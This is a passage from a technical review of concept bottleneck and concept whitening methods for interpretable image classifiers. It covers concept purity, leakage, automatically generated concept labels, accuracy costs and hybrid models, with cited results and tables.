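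The third check, which could more easily have failed, measured the AUC of each axis. This is the probability that a random image of the concept scores higher on the axis than a random image without it, and chance is 0.5. At the 16th layer of ResNet18, the AUC was 0.993 for "airplane", 0.966 for "person" and 0.906 for "bed". The axes generally had higher AUCs than both the best single unit of an ordinary network and concept directions fitted to an ordinary network after training.

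At the second layer, the three AUCs were only 0.818, 0.757 and 0.692, and the names fit the axes poorly. The images that scored highest for "airplane" showed white or grey objects on a blue background, and those for "bed" had warm colours. A photograph of a blue bed ranked higher on "airplane" than on "bed" in the early layers, and the order reversed only deeper in the network. Chen and colleagues reasonably present this as a way to watch a concept develop from layer to layer, but a reader who saw only the label on an early axis would misread it.

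### What the later layers still receive

Unlike a bottleneck, which discards whatever its concept scores leave out, whitening and rotation lose no information, because both steps can be reversed (provided the data vary in every direction). The later layers receive the same information as before on different axes, which helps explain why accuracy hardly changes. This also means the network can make predictions without using the named concepts.

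Chen and colleagues used concept whitening to train ResNet18 to recognise malignant skin lesions in 9,058 images, with axes for "age under 20" and "size at least 10 mm". Balanced accuracy was 72.3%, against 71.7% without whitening. They measured each axis's importance by shuffling its values across the test images and recording how much the loss rose. Shuffling "age" made no difference, and "size" ranked around the top quarter of the layer's 512 axes. The most important axis had not been assigned a concept. The images that activated it most suggested that it responded to the lesion's border, and an irregular border is a well-known sign of melanoma. The concept layer did not explain the diagnosis, but it was useful for showing that the chosen concepts had missed the main evidence.

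*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, lists the unnamed units among the method's limits. Naming all 500 units of a layer would require loading examples of 500 concepts during training, and the steps from the layer to the answer would still be opaque.

The right angles between axes cause a separate problem when concepts occur together. Suppose half of all photographs show sky and a fifth show an airplane, always against the sky. The true labels then have a correlation of 0.5, so two uncorrelated scores cannot both match them. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that full decorrelation may be too strict, and proposed giving related concepts a shared group of axes that may correlate within the group. *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification* (2023) similarly relaxes the method by adding a constraint that preserves parent-child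 relations among 21 concepts.

### Predicting every digit from every axis

Even with unnamed axes present, whitening might confine the information about each concept to that concept's own axis. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, a wider study of leakage. The task was to tell whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 6 is below 4. The concepts "is 1", "is 2" and "is 3" are enough to determine the answer. They put a whitening module with eight units at the end of a small image network, aligned one unit with "is 1" and another with "is 2", and left the remaining six to learn "is 3".

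Most of their training runs reached a high AUC for only one of the two aligned concepts. They reported a run that exceeded 0.9 for both and passed the correlation and similarity checks, so it had worked by the method's own standards. They then trained a second small network to predict each of the three concepts from the feature map of one unit at a time. Its accuracy was over 95% for every concept from every unit, including units that had not been aligned with a concept.

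That figure is less extreme than it sounds, because each digit makes up about a sixth of the data and always answering "no" would be right about 83% of the time. It is still far higher than would be possible with a pure axis, because knowing only the true value of "is 1" can't raise accuracy at guessing "is 2" above 83%.

The first reason for the result is that the AUC check uses one summary number from each feature map, while a later layer can use the whole map. For example, a 2 × 2 map with a 4 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere has the same mean and maximum as one with the 4 in the bottom right, so any summary built from those values is the same for both. A convolutional layer can tell the two maps apart, and the network could learn to use the position of the 4 to carry information about another concept.

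In this network, however, only pooling and one linear layer came after the whitening module. The last layer received only one averaged value per unit, so the second network could use patterns that the last layer could not. The objection is stronger when the module sits earlier, as it did in most of Chen and colleagues' experiments, because later convolutions then receive the whole map.

The second reason is that uncorrelated numbers can still depend on each other. Correlation measures only how closely two quantities follow a straight line. In the four-image example, the rotated scores have a correlation of exactly zero. Yet the "bed" score is 0 whenever the "airplane" score is 1.41 or −1.41, and nonzero whenever the "airplane" score is 0. An "airplane" score of 0 therefore doubles the chance that the image shows a bed, from one in four to one in two.

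The rotation created this dependence. Before it, the whitened values covered all four combinations of 1 and −1 equally often, so they were independent. Independent component analysis, an older technique for separating mixed signals, also starts by whitening the data but then looks for the rotation that makes the components independent. *Independent Component Analysis by Robust Distance Correlation* (2025) does this with distance covariance, which measures any form of dependence. In the example, the distance covariance is 0 before the rotation and 0.125 after it. Concept whitening chooses its rotation to match the concept examples, and that objective does not reward independence.

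Mahinpei and colleagues also looked at the last layer's weights, which a reader might take as the importance of each concept. The weight was 0.874 for the "is 1" unit and 0.056 for the "is 2" unit, although both concepts matter equally to the task. The network presumably got much of the information it needed about 2s from other units.

One chosen run of a very small network is weak evidence about the method in general. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) tested the method more broadly in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, with five training runs per method on tabular data and generated images of simple shapes. They measured how well each learned concept predicts every other concept, and compared that with how well the true labels predict one another. In the digit data, for example, a true "is 1" label predicts "is 2" with an AUC of 0.6, so only predictability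 beyond that level would count as impurity.

Whole feature maps were more impure than single summary values, as the first of the two reasons implies, but the summary values were impure too. By this measure, whitening did no better than methods that learn without concept labels, and sometimes did worse. Ordinary bottlenecks with probability scores were the purest. Chen and colleagues' experiment would suggest the opposite ranking, because a layer trained to classify concepts separated them poorly there. The angles between concepts are evidently not a reliable measure of how much information their axes share, even when those angles are wide.

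### Uses and alternatives since 2025

Researchers have since applied the method beyond photographs. Joseph, Kiem and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds*, used it on a family of layered crystals. Their network identified how the layers stack with 84.9% accuracy, against 85.6% with batch normalisation, and performed somewhat better than the batch-normalised version when they added heavy noise to the concept values in training. For a second task, predicting magnetic order, they used nine graded concepts, such as electron counts and the strength of magnetic coupling between atoms. The best-aligned concepts reached an R² of about 0.6, and the main coupling concepts 0.4 to 0.5. An R² of 0.5 means that the axis captures only half of the variation in the physical quantity it is supposed to represent. Belo, Soares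 and Guimaraes (2025), in *Keep CALM and Avoid Harmful Content*, whiten and rotate the last layer of a language model without retraining it, set the axes linked to harmful answers to zero, and reverse the transformation.

Zhou and Gerych (2026), in *ConceptBasis*, point out that concept whitening fits an axis to the average of its example images, so an "airplane" axis also captures the sky behind the airplanes. Cropping the examples, as Chen and colleagues did, removes only part of the background. Zhou and Gerych instead label every image for all 256 of their concepts and estimate each concept's effect with the others held constant. They then train a small network on top of a vision-language model to push the resulting directions apart.

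To test the directions, they added up ten of them to describe an image and searched for that image among 278 candidates. It appeared in the top five 72.8% of the time. When they skipped the extra training and replaced the directions with the nearest set at exact right angles, the figure was 65.7%, which suggests that making the directions perpendicular cannot remove overlap that remains in the activations. However, plain averages were better at detecting a single concept, with an AUC of 0.907 against 0.868, because they retain overlap between related concepts, and sky is good evidence for an airplane.

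## Getting concepts without hand labels

Crowdworkers made about 3.7 million yes-or-no judgments to label CUB. Labelling ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, with 4,500 concepts would take over four billion. Few model builders can pay for that, and in medicine only specialists with little time can judge the concepts. Since 2022, researchers have increasingly taken concept scores from existing networks. Their methods differ in where the list of concepts comes from and how they detect each concept in an image.

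### Directions in a frozen network

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from a finished image classifier and leave its weights alone. Close to its output, such a network turns each image into an embedding z, a list of a few hundred or thousand numbers. For each concept, they collect images that show it and images that don't, and fit a linear classifier that finds the flat boundary between the two groups of embeddings. They used 50 pairs of images per concept. The vector c perpendicular to the boundary is the concept's direction, and an image's score for the concept is

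(z · c) / ‖c‖².

For example, the embedding (3, 1) and the direction (2, 0) give a score of 6/4 = 1.5. The example images can come from another dataset, so nobody has to label the training images with concepts. A sparse linear label predictor, in which most weights are zero, then learns the task from the scores.

The directions resemble the probes that Koh and colleagues fitted to finished networks. Koh's group objected that a probe can find a concept but gives no clear way to change that concept alone inside the network. A post-hoc bottleneck avoids this problem because its label predictor uses only the concept scores, and a person can overwrite any of them. The scores can still be inaccurate, since a direction can respond to the usual background of its example images, as the axes in concept whitening do.

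For skin lesions, Yuksekgonul and colleagues used eight concepts that dermatologists look for, such as a "blue-whitish veil". The model's AUC for detecting malignant lesions was 0.947, compared with 0.963 for the original network. On a second collection of lesions, it was 0.736 compared with 0.821. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe the bottleneck as matching the original on both collections, but the loss on the second is substantial. A bottleneck with 170 general-purpose concepts reached 52.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 70.1% for the original network. A variant with a side channel recovered most of the loss.

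If the frozen network is CLIP's image encoder, even the example images are unnecessary. CLIP's training gives an image and its caption similar embeddings, so the embedding of the word "stripes" can serve as the direction for stripes. Yuksekgonul and colleagues raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 60.0% with 527 concepts from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts such as "a cat has whiskers". They warned that CLIP is less reliable on specialist concepts, including the blue-whitish veil.

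### A language model writes the list

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, automated the list as well. For each class, they asked the language model GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising it, the things most often seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They ran each prompt twice and pooled the answers. Filters then deleted

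- concepts longer than 30 characters
- concepts too close in meaning to a class name, since "lemon" would explain nothing about the class "lemon"
- near-duplicates of other concepts
- concepts that CLIP barely detects even in the five training images that match them best.

CLIP also supplies the training targets. Let p be the list of CLIP's similarities between one concept's text and every training image, and q the list of scores that the concept's unit gives to the same images. The unit's scores are a linear function of the frozen network's embedding, and this network can be any image classifier. Oikarinen and colleagues standardise both lists to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, cube every entry, and train the layer to maximise the sum over all concepts of

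sim(q, p) = (q³ · p³) / (‖q³‖ ‖p³‖),

which lies between −1 and 1. Cubing makes the clearest examples count most. An image three standard deviations above the mean on both lists adds 729 to the numerator, while an image one standard deviation above adds 1. Without cubing, the contributions would be 9 and 1. After training, a last filter removes any concept whose similarity on held-out images is below 0.45.

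The label predictor, with weights W and bias b, minimises

Σ L_Y(W g(x) + b, y) + λ [ ½(1 − α) ‖W‖² + α ‖W‖₁ ].

The first term in the brackets uses the sum of the squared weights, and the second uses the sum of their absolute values. The second term produces the zeros, because cutting a weight from 0.01 to 0 lowers the sum of absolute values as much as cutting one from 1.01 to 1, but hardly changes the sum of squares. Oikarinen and colleagues set α to 0.99 and chose λ so that each class kept 25 to 35 concepts.

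On ImageNet, the label-free model reached 71.95% accuracy with 4,505 concepts, compared with 76.13% for the unconstrained network. A sparse predictor fitted to the network's unnamed features reached 74.35%, so sparsity accounts for about 1.8 of the 4.2 points lost and the concept layer for the other 2.4. On three of the other four datasets, the label-free model beat the sparse predictor on unnamed features. This can happen because each concept score mixes all of the network's features, so 30 concept weights can draw on more features than 30 feature weights can.

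Oikarinen and colleagues also list 74.3% accuracy on CUB, against 59.6% for the post-hoc method. But they measured the original network at 76.7%, while Yuksekgonul and colleagues had measured a network from the same public source at 61.2%. Each method lost roughly two points relative to its original network, so the comparison is weak evidence of which is better.

High accuracy is weak evidence that such a model uses its concepts. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* that two consecutive linear steps are equivalent to one. With enough concepts, the model can therefore match any linear classifier on the raw embedding, regardless of what the concepts are called. Their model's accuracy stayed above 85% on 100 ImageNet classes when they replaced the concepts with random strings. They propose putting a nonlinear step inside the concept encoder.

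Specialist fields need a replacement for CLIP that suits their images. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adapts the procedure to chest x-rays. GPT-4o proposes concepts, and CXR-CLIP, a version of CLIP trained on medical images, filters and scores them. To get yes-or-no labels, the method sorts each concept's scores into two clusters, high and low. Nobody has to choose a cut-off, but clustering produces two groups even when every x-ray shows the concept or none does.

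### Selecting from 500 sentences per class

Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, gathered far more raw material. GPT-3 wrote 500 sentences about each class from five templates, such as a request to describe what an axolotl looks like. A smaller language model split the sentences into short phrases, and a text search removed the class names. From the resulting candidates S, the method picks a set C, by default 50 phrases per class, with a high value of

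F(C) = α Σ D(c) + β Σ max cos(s, c),

where the first sum runs over the chosen phrases c, and the second runs over all candidates s and takes, for each, its similarity to the closest chosen phrase.

D is higher for phrases that single out a few classes. To compute it, the method averages CLIP's similarity between the phrase and the training images of each class, rescales these averages into shares that sum to one across classes, and takes the negative entropy. With three classes, shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give D = −0.64, while equal shares give −1.10. The second sum is higher when the phrases are varied, since a paraphrase of a phrase already in C adds almost nothing to it. A greedy search repeatedly adds the phrase that raises F most.

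CLIP's similarities serve as the concept scores, so only the label predictor needs training. It starts with higher weights between each class and the phrases written for it. These starting weights help when images are scarce. Averaged over 11 datasets, the model reached 63.4% accuracy with one training image per class, against 51.7% for a linear classifier on CLIP's embeddings. With all the training images, it was slightly behind the linear classifier, at 85.7% against 87.4%. Picking the phrases at random still gave 85.1%, so the choice of phrases hardly affected accuracy with that much data.

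Yang and colleagues also showed crowdworkers the highest-weighted phrases, each with ten images of the class it was meant to describe. On average, the workers said a phrase applied to 24.0% of the images. Some of the other 76% must be cases where the phrase is true of the class but the photograph doesn't show the feature. That explanation is less plausible for the second test, which used the ten images that CLIP had ranked as the best matches for each phrase. The workers said the phrases applied to only 14.1% of these, compared with 22.5% for randomly chosen phrases. Yang and colleagues suggest that selection favours specific phrases, which are harder for CLIP to recognise. The workers judged about 5% of the phrases non-visual and 8% nonsensical. The top three phrases for the tiger lily included its scientific name.

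### An object detector marks the place

CLIP compares a phrase with the whole image, so a high score doesn't show where the concept is, or whether it is there at all. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) replaces CLIP with Grounding DINO, a detector that takes a phrase and draws boxes around matching parts of the image, each with a confidence score. For a photograph of a blue jay, the detector receives the phrases that a language model suggested for blue jays. A phrase counts as present if it gets at least one box with confidence above 0.15, and the method drops phrases that get no box in any training image. The concept encoder then trains on these yes-or-no labels. It also trains on crops of single boxes, in which only the boxed concept counts as present. This should teach it to recognise a blue wing without the rest of the bird.

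The detector looks only for phrases that the language model suggested for the image's own class, and every other phrase counts as absent. If "blue wings" is on the list for blue jays but not on the list for indigo buntings, every bunting gets the label "no blue wings". The concept labels therefore depend on the class label, much as they do in CUB's majority vote.

Srivastava and colleagues checked the detector against CUB's labels. It found 97% of the concepts labeled as present, but only 72% of the concepts it marked had that label. They consider the effect of these false positives minimal, partly because the finished model is accurate. With an average of five concepts per class, the model reached 75.8% accuracy on CUB, close to the original network's 76.7%. A label-free model with the same limit reached 53.5%, although an untrained concept layer with random weights reached 68.9%.

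In a separate experiment, Srivastava and colleagues took trained models and kept only the five largest weights for each class. This changed 49% of the label-free model's predictions and 81% of Language in a Bottle's. An explanation that lists only the top five concepts therefore omits much of what decided those models' answers. Only 0.12% of predictions changed for the researchers' own model, which is unsurprising because it had only about five weights per class to begin with.

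### Finding features first and naming them afterwards

A list written in advance may contain concepts that the network cannot detect. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, reverse the order with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild an embedding from a few entries in a large dictionary. It turns CLIP's image embedding z into a longer list of feature strengths h, then multiplies h by a matrix D to get back an approximation of z:

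h = ReLU(E z), ẑ = D h, with loss ‖ẑ − z‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the second term of the loss pushes most positive values to zero as well, so only a few features are active for each image. Training needs images but no labels of any kind. Rao and colleagues used CC3M, a general collection of web images.

Each feature's column in D is a vector in the same space as CLIP's text embeddings. Rao and colleagues compare this column with the embeddings of the 20,000 most frequent English words and name the feature after the closest word. They then freeze the layer and fit a sparse linear predictor for each new task. With one of CLIP's smaller encoders, the predictor reached 72.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 73.3% for a linear classifier on the raw embedding. On Places365, the scene dataset, both reached about 53.5%.

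The quality of the names depends on the vocabulary. Two features both got a name for bridges until Rao and colleagues added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the list, which gave them separate names. When they instead removed the word "bridge", the features became "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a well-known arch bridge and suspension bridge respectively. In one explanation, "toaster" contributed to the label "junkyard", apparently because of a corroded surface. Volunteers rated the features as more coherent than CLIP's raw units, and the features' names as more accurate. But the ratings fell as the match between feature and word got weaker, and some of the worst-matched features had no theme that people could recognise. The similarity between a feature and its name is therefore worth publishing with the name.

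*Concepts from Representations* (2026) also extracts concepts from the network first, but names them with multimodal language models, which summarise and score each concept. It then selects a set of concepts and rebuilds each image's embedding from a sparse combination of them. A disadvantage of all discovery methods is that the builder cannot choose the vocabulary. A radiologist who needs "joint space narrowing" can use it only if the network has a feature for it.

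### Machine labels against expert labels

The easiest errors to spot are concept names that nobody could verify from a photograph. The label-free model's concepts for CUB include "a loud, harsh cry". CLIP still returns a similarity between each photograph and this phrase, and the layer learns to reproduce it, presumably from the look of birds that people describe as noisy. A user would then read that the model recognised a bird by its cry. Box detection doesn't reliably prevent this. VLG-CBM's list contains "a loud caw", which means that the detector drew a box for that phrase in at least one image.

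These examples come from Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, the most thorough comparison of machine labels with expert ones, which appeared as a preprint in April 2025 and in the journal *Machine Learning* a year later. They gave every model the same expert-written concept list, so that differences would come from the labels alone. This excluded Discover-then-Name, which cannot work from a fixed list. They used three datasets:

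- Shapes3D, computer-generated scenes with 42 concepts for colours, sizes and shapes, where the task is to say whether the object is a red pill
- CelebA, with 39 concepts for faces, where the task is to predict gender
- CUB, with the usual 112 concepts and 200 species.

The table shows how well three sources of labels agreed with the experts. Precision is the share of the machine's positive labels that are right, and recall is the share of actual positives that it finds.

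| Source of labels | Shapes3D precision / recall | CelebA precision / recall | CUB precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

LLaVA, a chat model that accepts images, answered a yes-or-no question about each concept. No source was good on all three datasets. Results were worst on Shapes3D, even though its concepts are as simple as "red wall". Debole and colleagues suspect that rendered scenes look too different from the photographs these models learned from.

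The figures for CUB should be interpreted with caution. Srivastava and colleagues had reported a precision of 0.72 for the detector on the same 112 concepts, and neither paper explains the difference, though they may average differently. Debole and colleagues' prompt for LLaVA also has a placeholder for the class name. A language model given the words "northern cardinal" can answer "red" without using the image, and CUB's class-level labels make that answer correct by definition.

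In one known pattern of error, CLIP gives a high score to a concept that isn't visible when related ones are. In *CHOQOLATE*, Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026) plotted CLIP's scores for "hair", "muzzle" and "tail" on pictures of cats, dogs and cars. The three scores rise and fall together, and "tail" is high even for cats whose faces fill the picture.

### Good answers from poor concepts

Debole and colleagues then trained five models on each dataset, five times each. One was an ordinary bottleneck trained on expert labels, one was trained on LLaVA's answers, and the other three were the label-free model, Language in a Bottle and VLG-CBM. Each cell below gives the task's F1 score (which combines precision and recall), the quality of the concept scores, and leakage, the only one of the three where lower is better.

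| Model | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.18 | 0.95 / 0.75 / 0.41 | 0.69 / 0.91 / 0.10 |
| LLaVA labels | 0.54 / 0.17 / 0.14 | 0.95 / 0.51 / 0.99 | 0.66 / 0.43 / 0.02 |
| Language in a Bottle | 0.76 / 0.31 / 0.81 | 0.97 / 0.38 / 0.42 | 0.27 / 0.25 / 0.01 |
| Label-free | 0.96 / 0.31 / 0.64 | 0.99 / 0.41 / 0.53 | 0.68 / 0.25 / 0.01 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 / 0.24 / 0.06 | 0.98 / 0.32 / 0.92 | 0.60 / 0.79 / 0.02 |

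The label-free model is the clearest example of a model whose task accuracy gives no reason to suspect its explanations. On CUB, it identified species about as well as the expert-labelled model (0.68 against 0.69), but its concept score was only 0.25 against 0.91. On CelebA, it had the highest task score of all the models but a far lower concept score than the expert-labelled model.

The absolute concept scores are hard to interpret. Debole and colleagues describe them as areas under the ROC curve, for which guessing gives 0.5, so a value of 0.25 would mean that a model usually ranks images without a concept above images with it. The numbers look more like areas under a precision-recall curve, for which guessing gives roughly the fraction of images that have the concept. On Shapes3D that would average 0.12, because five of the 42 concepts apply to each image. Higher is better under both measures,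 so the ranking of the models holds.

To measure leakage, they sort the k concepts by how strongly the true labels correlate with the answer, weakest first. For each number ℓ from 1 to k, they train two linear classifiers to predict the answer from the first ℓ concepts, one using the true labels and one using the model's scores. If the model's scores do better, they must carry something that the true labels lack. The leakage score is

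LEAK = (1 / kZ) Σ max(F1_model(ℓ) − F1_true(ℓ), 0),

where Z is 1 minus the average of F1_true, so that the highest possible value is 1. Suppose there are three concepts, and the true labels give F1 scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, while the model's scores give 0.7, 0.75 and 0.85. The positive gaps are 0.2 and 0.15, Z is one third, and LEAK is 0.35 / (3 × ⅓) = 0.35.

A low leakage score can have several causes. Debole and colleagues caution that a model that is bad at the task will show little leakage, as Language in a Bottle does on CUB. CUB's class-level labels also identify the species almost by themselves, so no model can predict species much better than they do, and scores near zero there are weak evidence of clean concepts. On CelebA the measure is biased upward, and even the expert-labelled model scored 0.41. A graded score for "young" contains real detail about age that a yes-or-no label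 lacks, and the measure counts any help this gives as leakage.

Across all 75 training runs, task performance and leakage had a rank correlation of 0.64. The correlation was 0.97 on CUB alone, but the other two datasets showed no such relation. Debole and colleagues read this as evidence that leakage can raise task performance. However, the runs repeat only 15 combinations of model and dataset, and four of the five models on CUB have leakage between 0.01 and 0.02, so the correlation there mostly reflects tiny differences. The better-supported finding is that accurate concepts also tended to be better separated from each other, with a correlation of 0.86.

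These results describe the labelling models that builders were using up to 2025. Debole and colleagues left out larger models because of their cost, and current multimodal models are far more capable. New measurements are needed to show how well these newer models label concepts, and they are easy enough to make for each new concept list.

### Checking a list on a small sample

First, a person who knows the field can read the list and remove cries, scientific names and anything else that an image can't show, using the questions Yang and colleagues asked their crowdworkers. Reviewing a few thousand phrases takes a day or two.

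The next step is to compare the machine's labels with a person's, one concept at a time. A random sample contains few examples of rare concepts. If a concept appears in 5% of photographs, a sample of 200 will include only about ten examples. Sampling separately from the images the machine marked as showing the concept and from the rest is more efficient. Suppose a detector marks "crest" on 1,000 of 10,000 photographs. A birdwatcher checks 50 of these and finds a crest in 36, so precision is about 0.72, give or take 0.12. She then checks 50 of the 9,000 unmarked photographs and finds one crest, which suggests that the detector missed about 180. Recall is then 720 / (720 + 180) = 0.80. But finding one crest in 50 photographs is compatible with a true rate between almost zero and 11%, and so with a recall between 0.43 and 0.99. Most of the extra checking should therefore go to the unmarked images.

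Counting errors in similarity scores requires a cut-off. Debole and colleagues fitted a two-parameter logistic curve for each concept, using a small number of hand-labelled images. The cut-off will look more accurate on those images than on new ones, so precision and recall should be measured on a second hand-labelled set.

The sample should include some hard cases. For CLIP, these are images that show a related concept without the one in question, such as a cat's face with the tail out of view. For any method that uses class names, they are images of a single class in which the concept varies, such as male and female birds of one species. If the machine gives the males and females the same label, it is probably labelling the species rather than the concept.

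Tapli and colleagues offer a quick test of whether a list of concepts is relevant to a dataset, without hand labels. For each image, they scale the scores for all concepts to sum to one and compute the entropy, which is low when a few concepts stand out. The average entropy over the dataset distinguished relevant lists from irrelevant ones before any training. The test can help choose between two lists of the same length, but a model that scores "tail" far above other concepts for every cat, even when no tail is visible, would also produce low entropy.

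## What the bottleneck costs in accuracy

Even a model with well-checked concepts may predict less accurately than the same network without a bottleneck. Koh and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy in 2020, and their results are the historical baseline. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

| Model | Knee x-rays (OAI), RMSE | Birds (CUB), error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
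| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Ordinary network that also learns to predict the concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The ordinary network in the fourth row also has a narrow layer with one unit per concept, but it is trained without concept labels. Removing that layer barely changed the results (0.443 and 17.3%). The layer's narrowness therefore has almost no effect on accuracy in these tasks, and any loss comes from making the units match the concepts.

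On x-rays, the bottlenecks did at least as well as the ordinary network, and the gain probably comes from training on the extra concept labels. The network in the last row also trains on those labels, but its answer doesn't have to pass through the concepts, and its 0.425 is within random variation of the best bottlenecks' 0.418. On birds, the joint bottleneck trails the ordinary network by 2.4 points and the network in the last row by 3.7.

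The labels account for much of the difference between the two datasets, which Koh and colleagues left largely unexplained. Radiologists base the grade on the x-ray concepts, so an accurate encoder supplies nearly everything the grade depends on. The concept labels also describe each knee separately, which gives the network information that the grade lacks, whereas CUB's labels are set per class and add nothing about an individual photograph.

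The list of bird concepts should in principle be long enough, since the class-level labels almost determine the species. The accuracy loss must arise when the model predicts those labels from photographs that don't show every feature. A single linear layer then has to recover the species from the predicted scores. Joint training recovers most of the lost accuracy by letting the penalty for species errors adjust the scores.

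Koh and colleagues also analysed an idealised case in which every relationship is linear. The input has d features and the model has k concepts, whose labels have noise variance σ_C², while the answer has noise variance σ_Y². As the training set grows, an independent bottleneck's excess error (its error beyond the unavoidable noise), divided by an ordinary model's, is at most

((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

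With 1,000 features, 10 concepts, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, the ratio is at most 0.1. Swapping the two variances raises the bound to 0.91, so the bottleneck may have almost no advantage. Clean concept labels help most when the answers are noisy. But the analysis assumes that the answer depends on the input only through the concepts, so it doesn't apply when the concept list is incomplete.

### Fewer x-rays and unfamiliar backgrounds

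The x-ray bottleneck also needed fewer images. With about a quarter of the data, Koh and colleagues' sequential model performed about as well as the ordinary network did with all of it. But it needed more labels. Each knee has ten findings and a grade, so labeling a quarter of the images takes 2.75 times as many labels as grading the full set. This tradeoff makes sense when new x-rays are expensive and a doctor is already looking at the old ones. On CUB, the ordinary network and the joint bottleneck outperformed the other two bottlenecks at every training set size, and the joint model slightly outperformed the ordinary network only when data were scarce.

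Bottlenecks may also make a network more robust to changes in background. For a dataset they called TravelingBirds, Koh and colleagues cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new scene. In training, each species had its own kind of scene, so all robins might appear against the sky. At test time, they reassigned the scenes, so robins might appear on grassy plains instead. The ordinary network's error was 62.7%, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent bottlenecks and 49.6% for the sequential one.

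The difference arises because species share concepts. Every attribute belongs to at least ten species, so "black wings" appeared against at least ten kinds of scene in training and correlated only weakly with any one of them. The bottleneck models still misidentified nearly half the birds, and their concept error was about twice as high as on ordinary photographs. Koh and colleagues called this a toy experiment and cautioned that the benefit depends on the concepts and on what changes between training and use. They would not expect an arbitrary list of concepts to make a model more robust. A concept such as "near water" would encode the background in the concept layer.

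### When the list is too short

A concept set is incomplete if the input still helps to predict the answer once the true concepts are known. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes the condition for a complete set as

I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0.

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much seeing the input X reduces uncertainty about the answer Y, on average, for someone who already knows the concepts C. If it is clearly above zero, the concept set is incomplete.

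Suppose four equally common species differ only in their chests and heads. Species A has stripes and a crest, B has only stripes, C has only a crest, and D has neither. Two concepts, "striped chest" and "crested head", identify every bird. Without "crested head", A and B have the same concept values, and so do C and D. Even the best label predictor can only guess within each pair, so it is right half the time, however good the encoder is. The photograph shows which of the two species it is, so I(Y; X | C) is one bit.

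In general, the cap is the accuracy of guessing the most common answer for each combination of concept values. Kalampalikis and colleagues used eight clothing concepts that sort ten equally common classes into six groups, which caps accuracy at 60%. Adding three concepts about seasons raised the cap to 100%. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, by Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), uses the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100 as concepts and the 100 classes as answers. Each category contains five classes, so the cap is 20%.

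The cap applies only to a model that uses nothing but the true concept values. On the eight clothing concepts, two bottlenecks with hard concepts scored 52% and 58%, while an ordinary soft bottleneck scored 91.2%, close to the unrestricted network's 92.7%. The soft model appears to have lost almost nothing, but about 31 points of its accuracy must come from leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) lists incomplete concept sets among the causes of leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga likewise found that when he removed concepts from CUB, accuracy fell most for independently trained models, which leak less. (He also argues that some leakage is necessary in such cases.)

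Whether a concept set is complete can depend on who labelled it. Researchers have often treated CUB's concepts as complete, which is true of the class-level labels but not of the marks crowdworkers made on each photograph. Zabounidis and colleagues trained a bottleneck on those marks. It identified 47% of birds from its own predicted concept scores, but only 37% when they replaced those scores with the crowdworkers' marks. The lower figure is close to the 37.5% that Saralajew and colleagues got from the marks alone.

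### Adding units without names

The simplest remedy is a hybrid model, which adds unnamed units to the concept layer. The label predictor receives the k concept scores along with the values of these extra units, which can encode any information that helps predict the label. In the CIFAR-100 test, this raised accuracy from 11% to 60%.

A hybrid model loses much of the benefit of corrections, as Koh and colleagues had warned of side channels in general. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) tested hybrids on CUB and on CelebA's face photographs. The hybrids were highly accurate without corrections, but correcting them had little effect, and after several corrections even ordinary bottleneck models were more accurate.

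Yuksekgonul and colleagues keep the extra information separate. They first train a post-hoc bottleneck and freeze it, then fit a second linear predictor r to the original network's embedding z. The class scores are

f(ĉ) + r(z),

where ĉ holds the concept scores. Because r arrives last, it mainly learns what the concepts failed to explain. A user can also delete it and get back the original bottleneck, which isn't possible with a hybrid model that learned everything together.

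| Task and measure | Original network | Bottleneck | Bottleneck plus r |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 88.8% | 77.7% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | 70.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% |
| Skin lesions, first collection, AUC | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| Skin lesions, second collection, AUC | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

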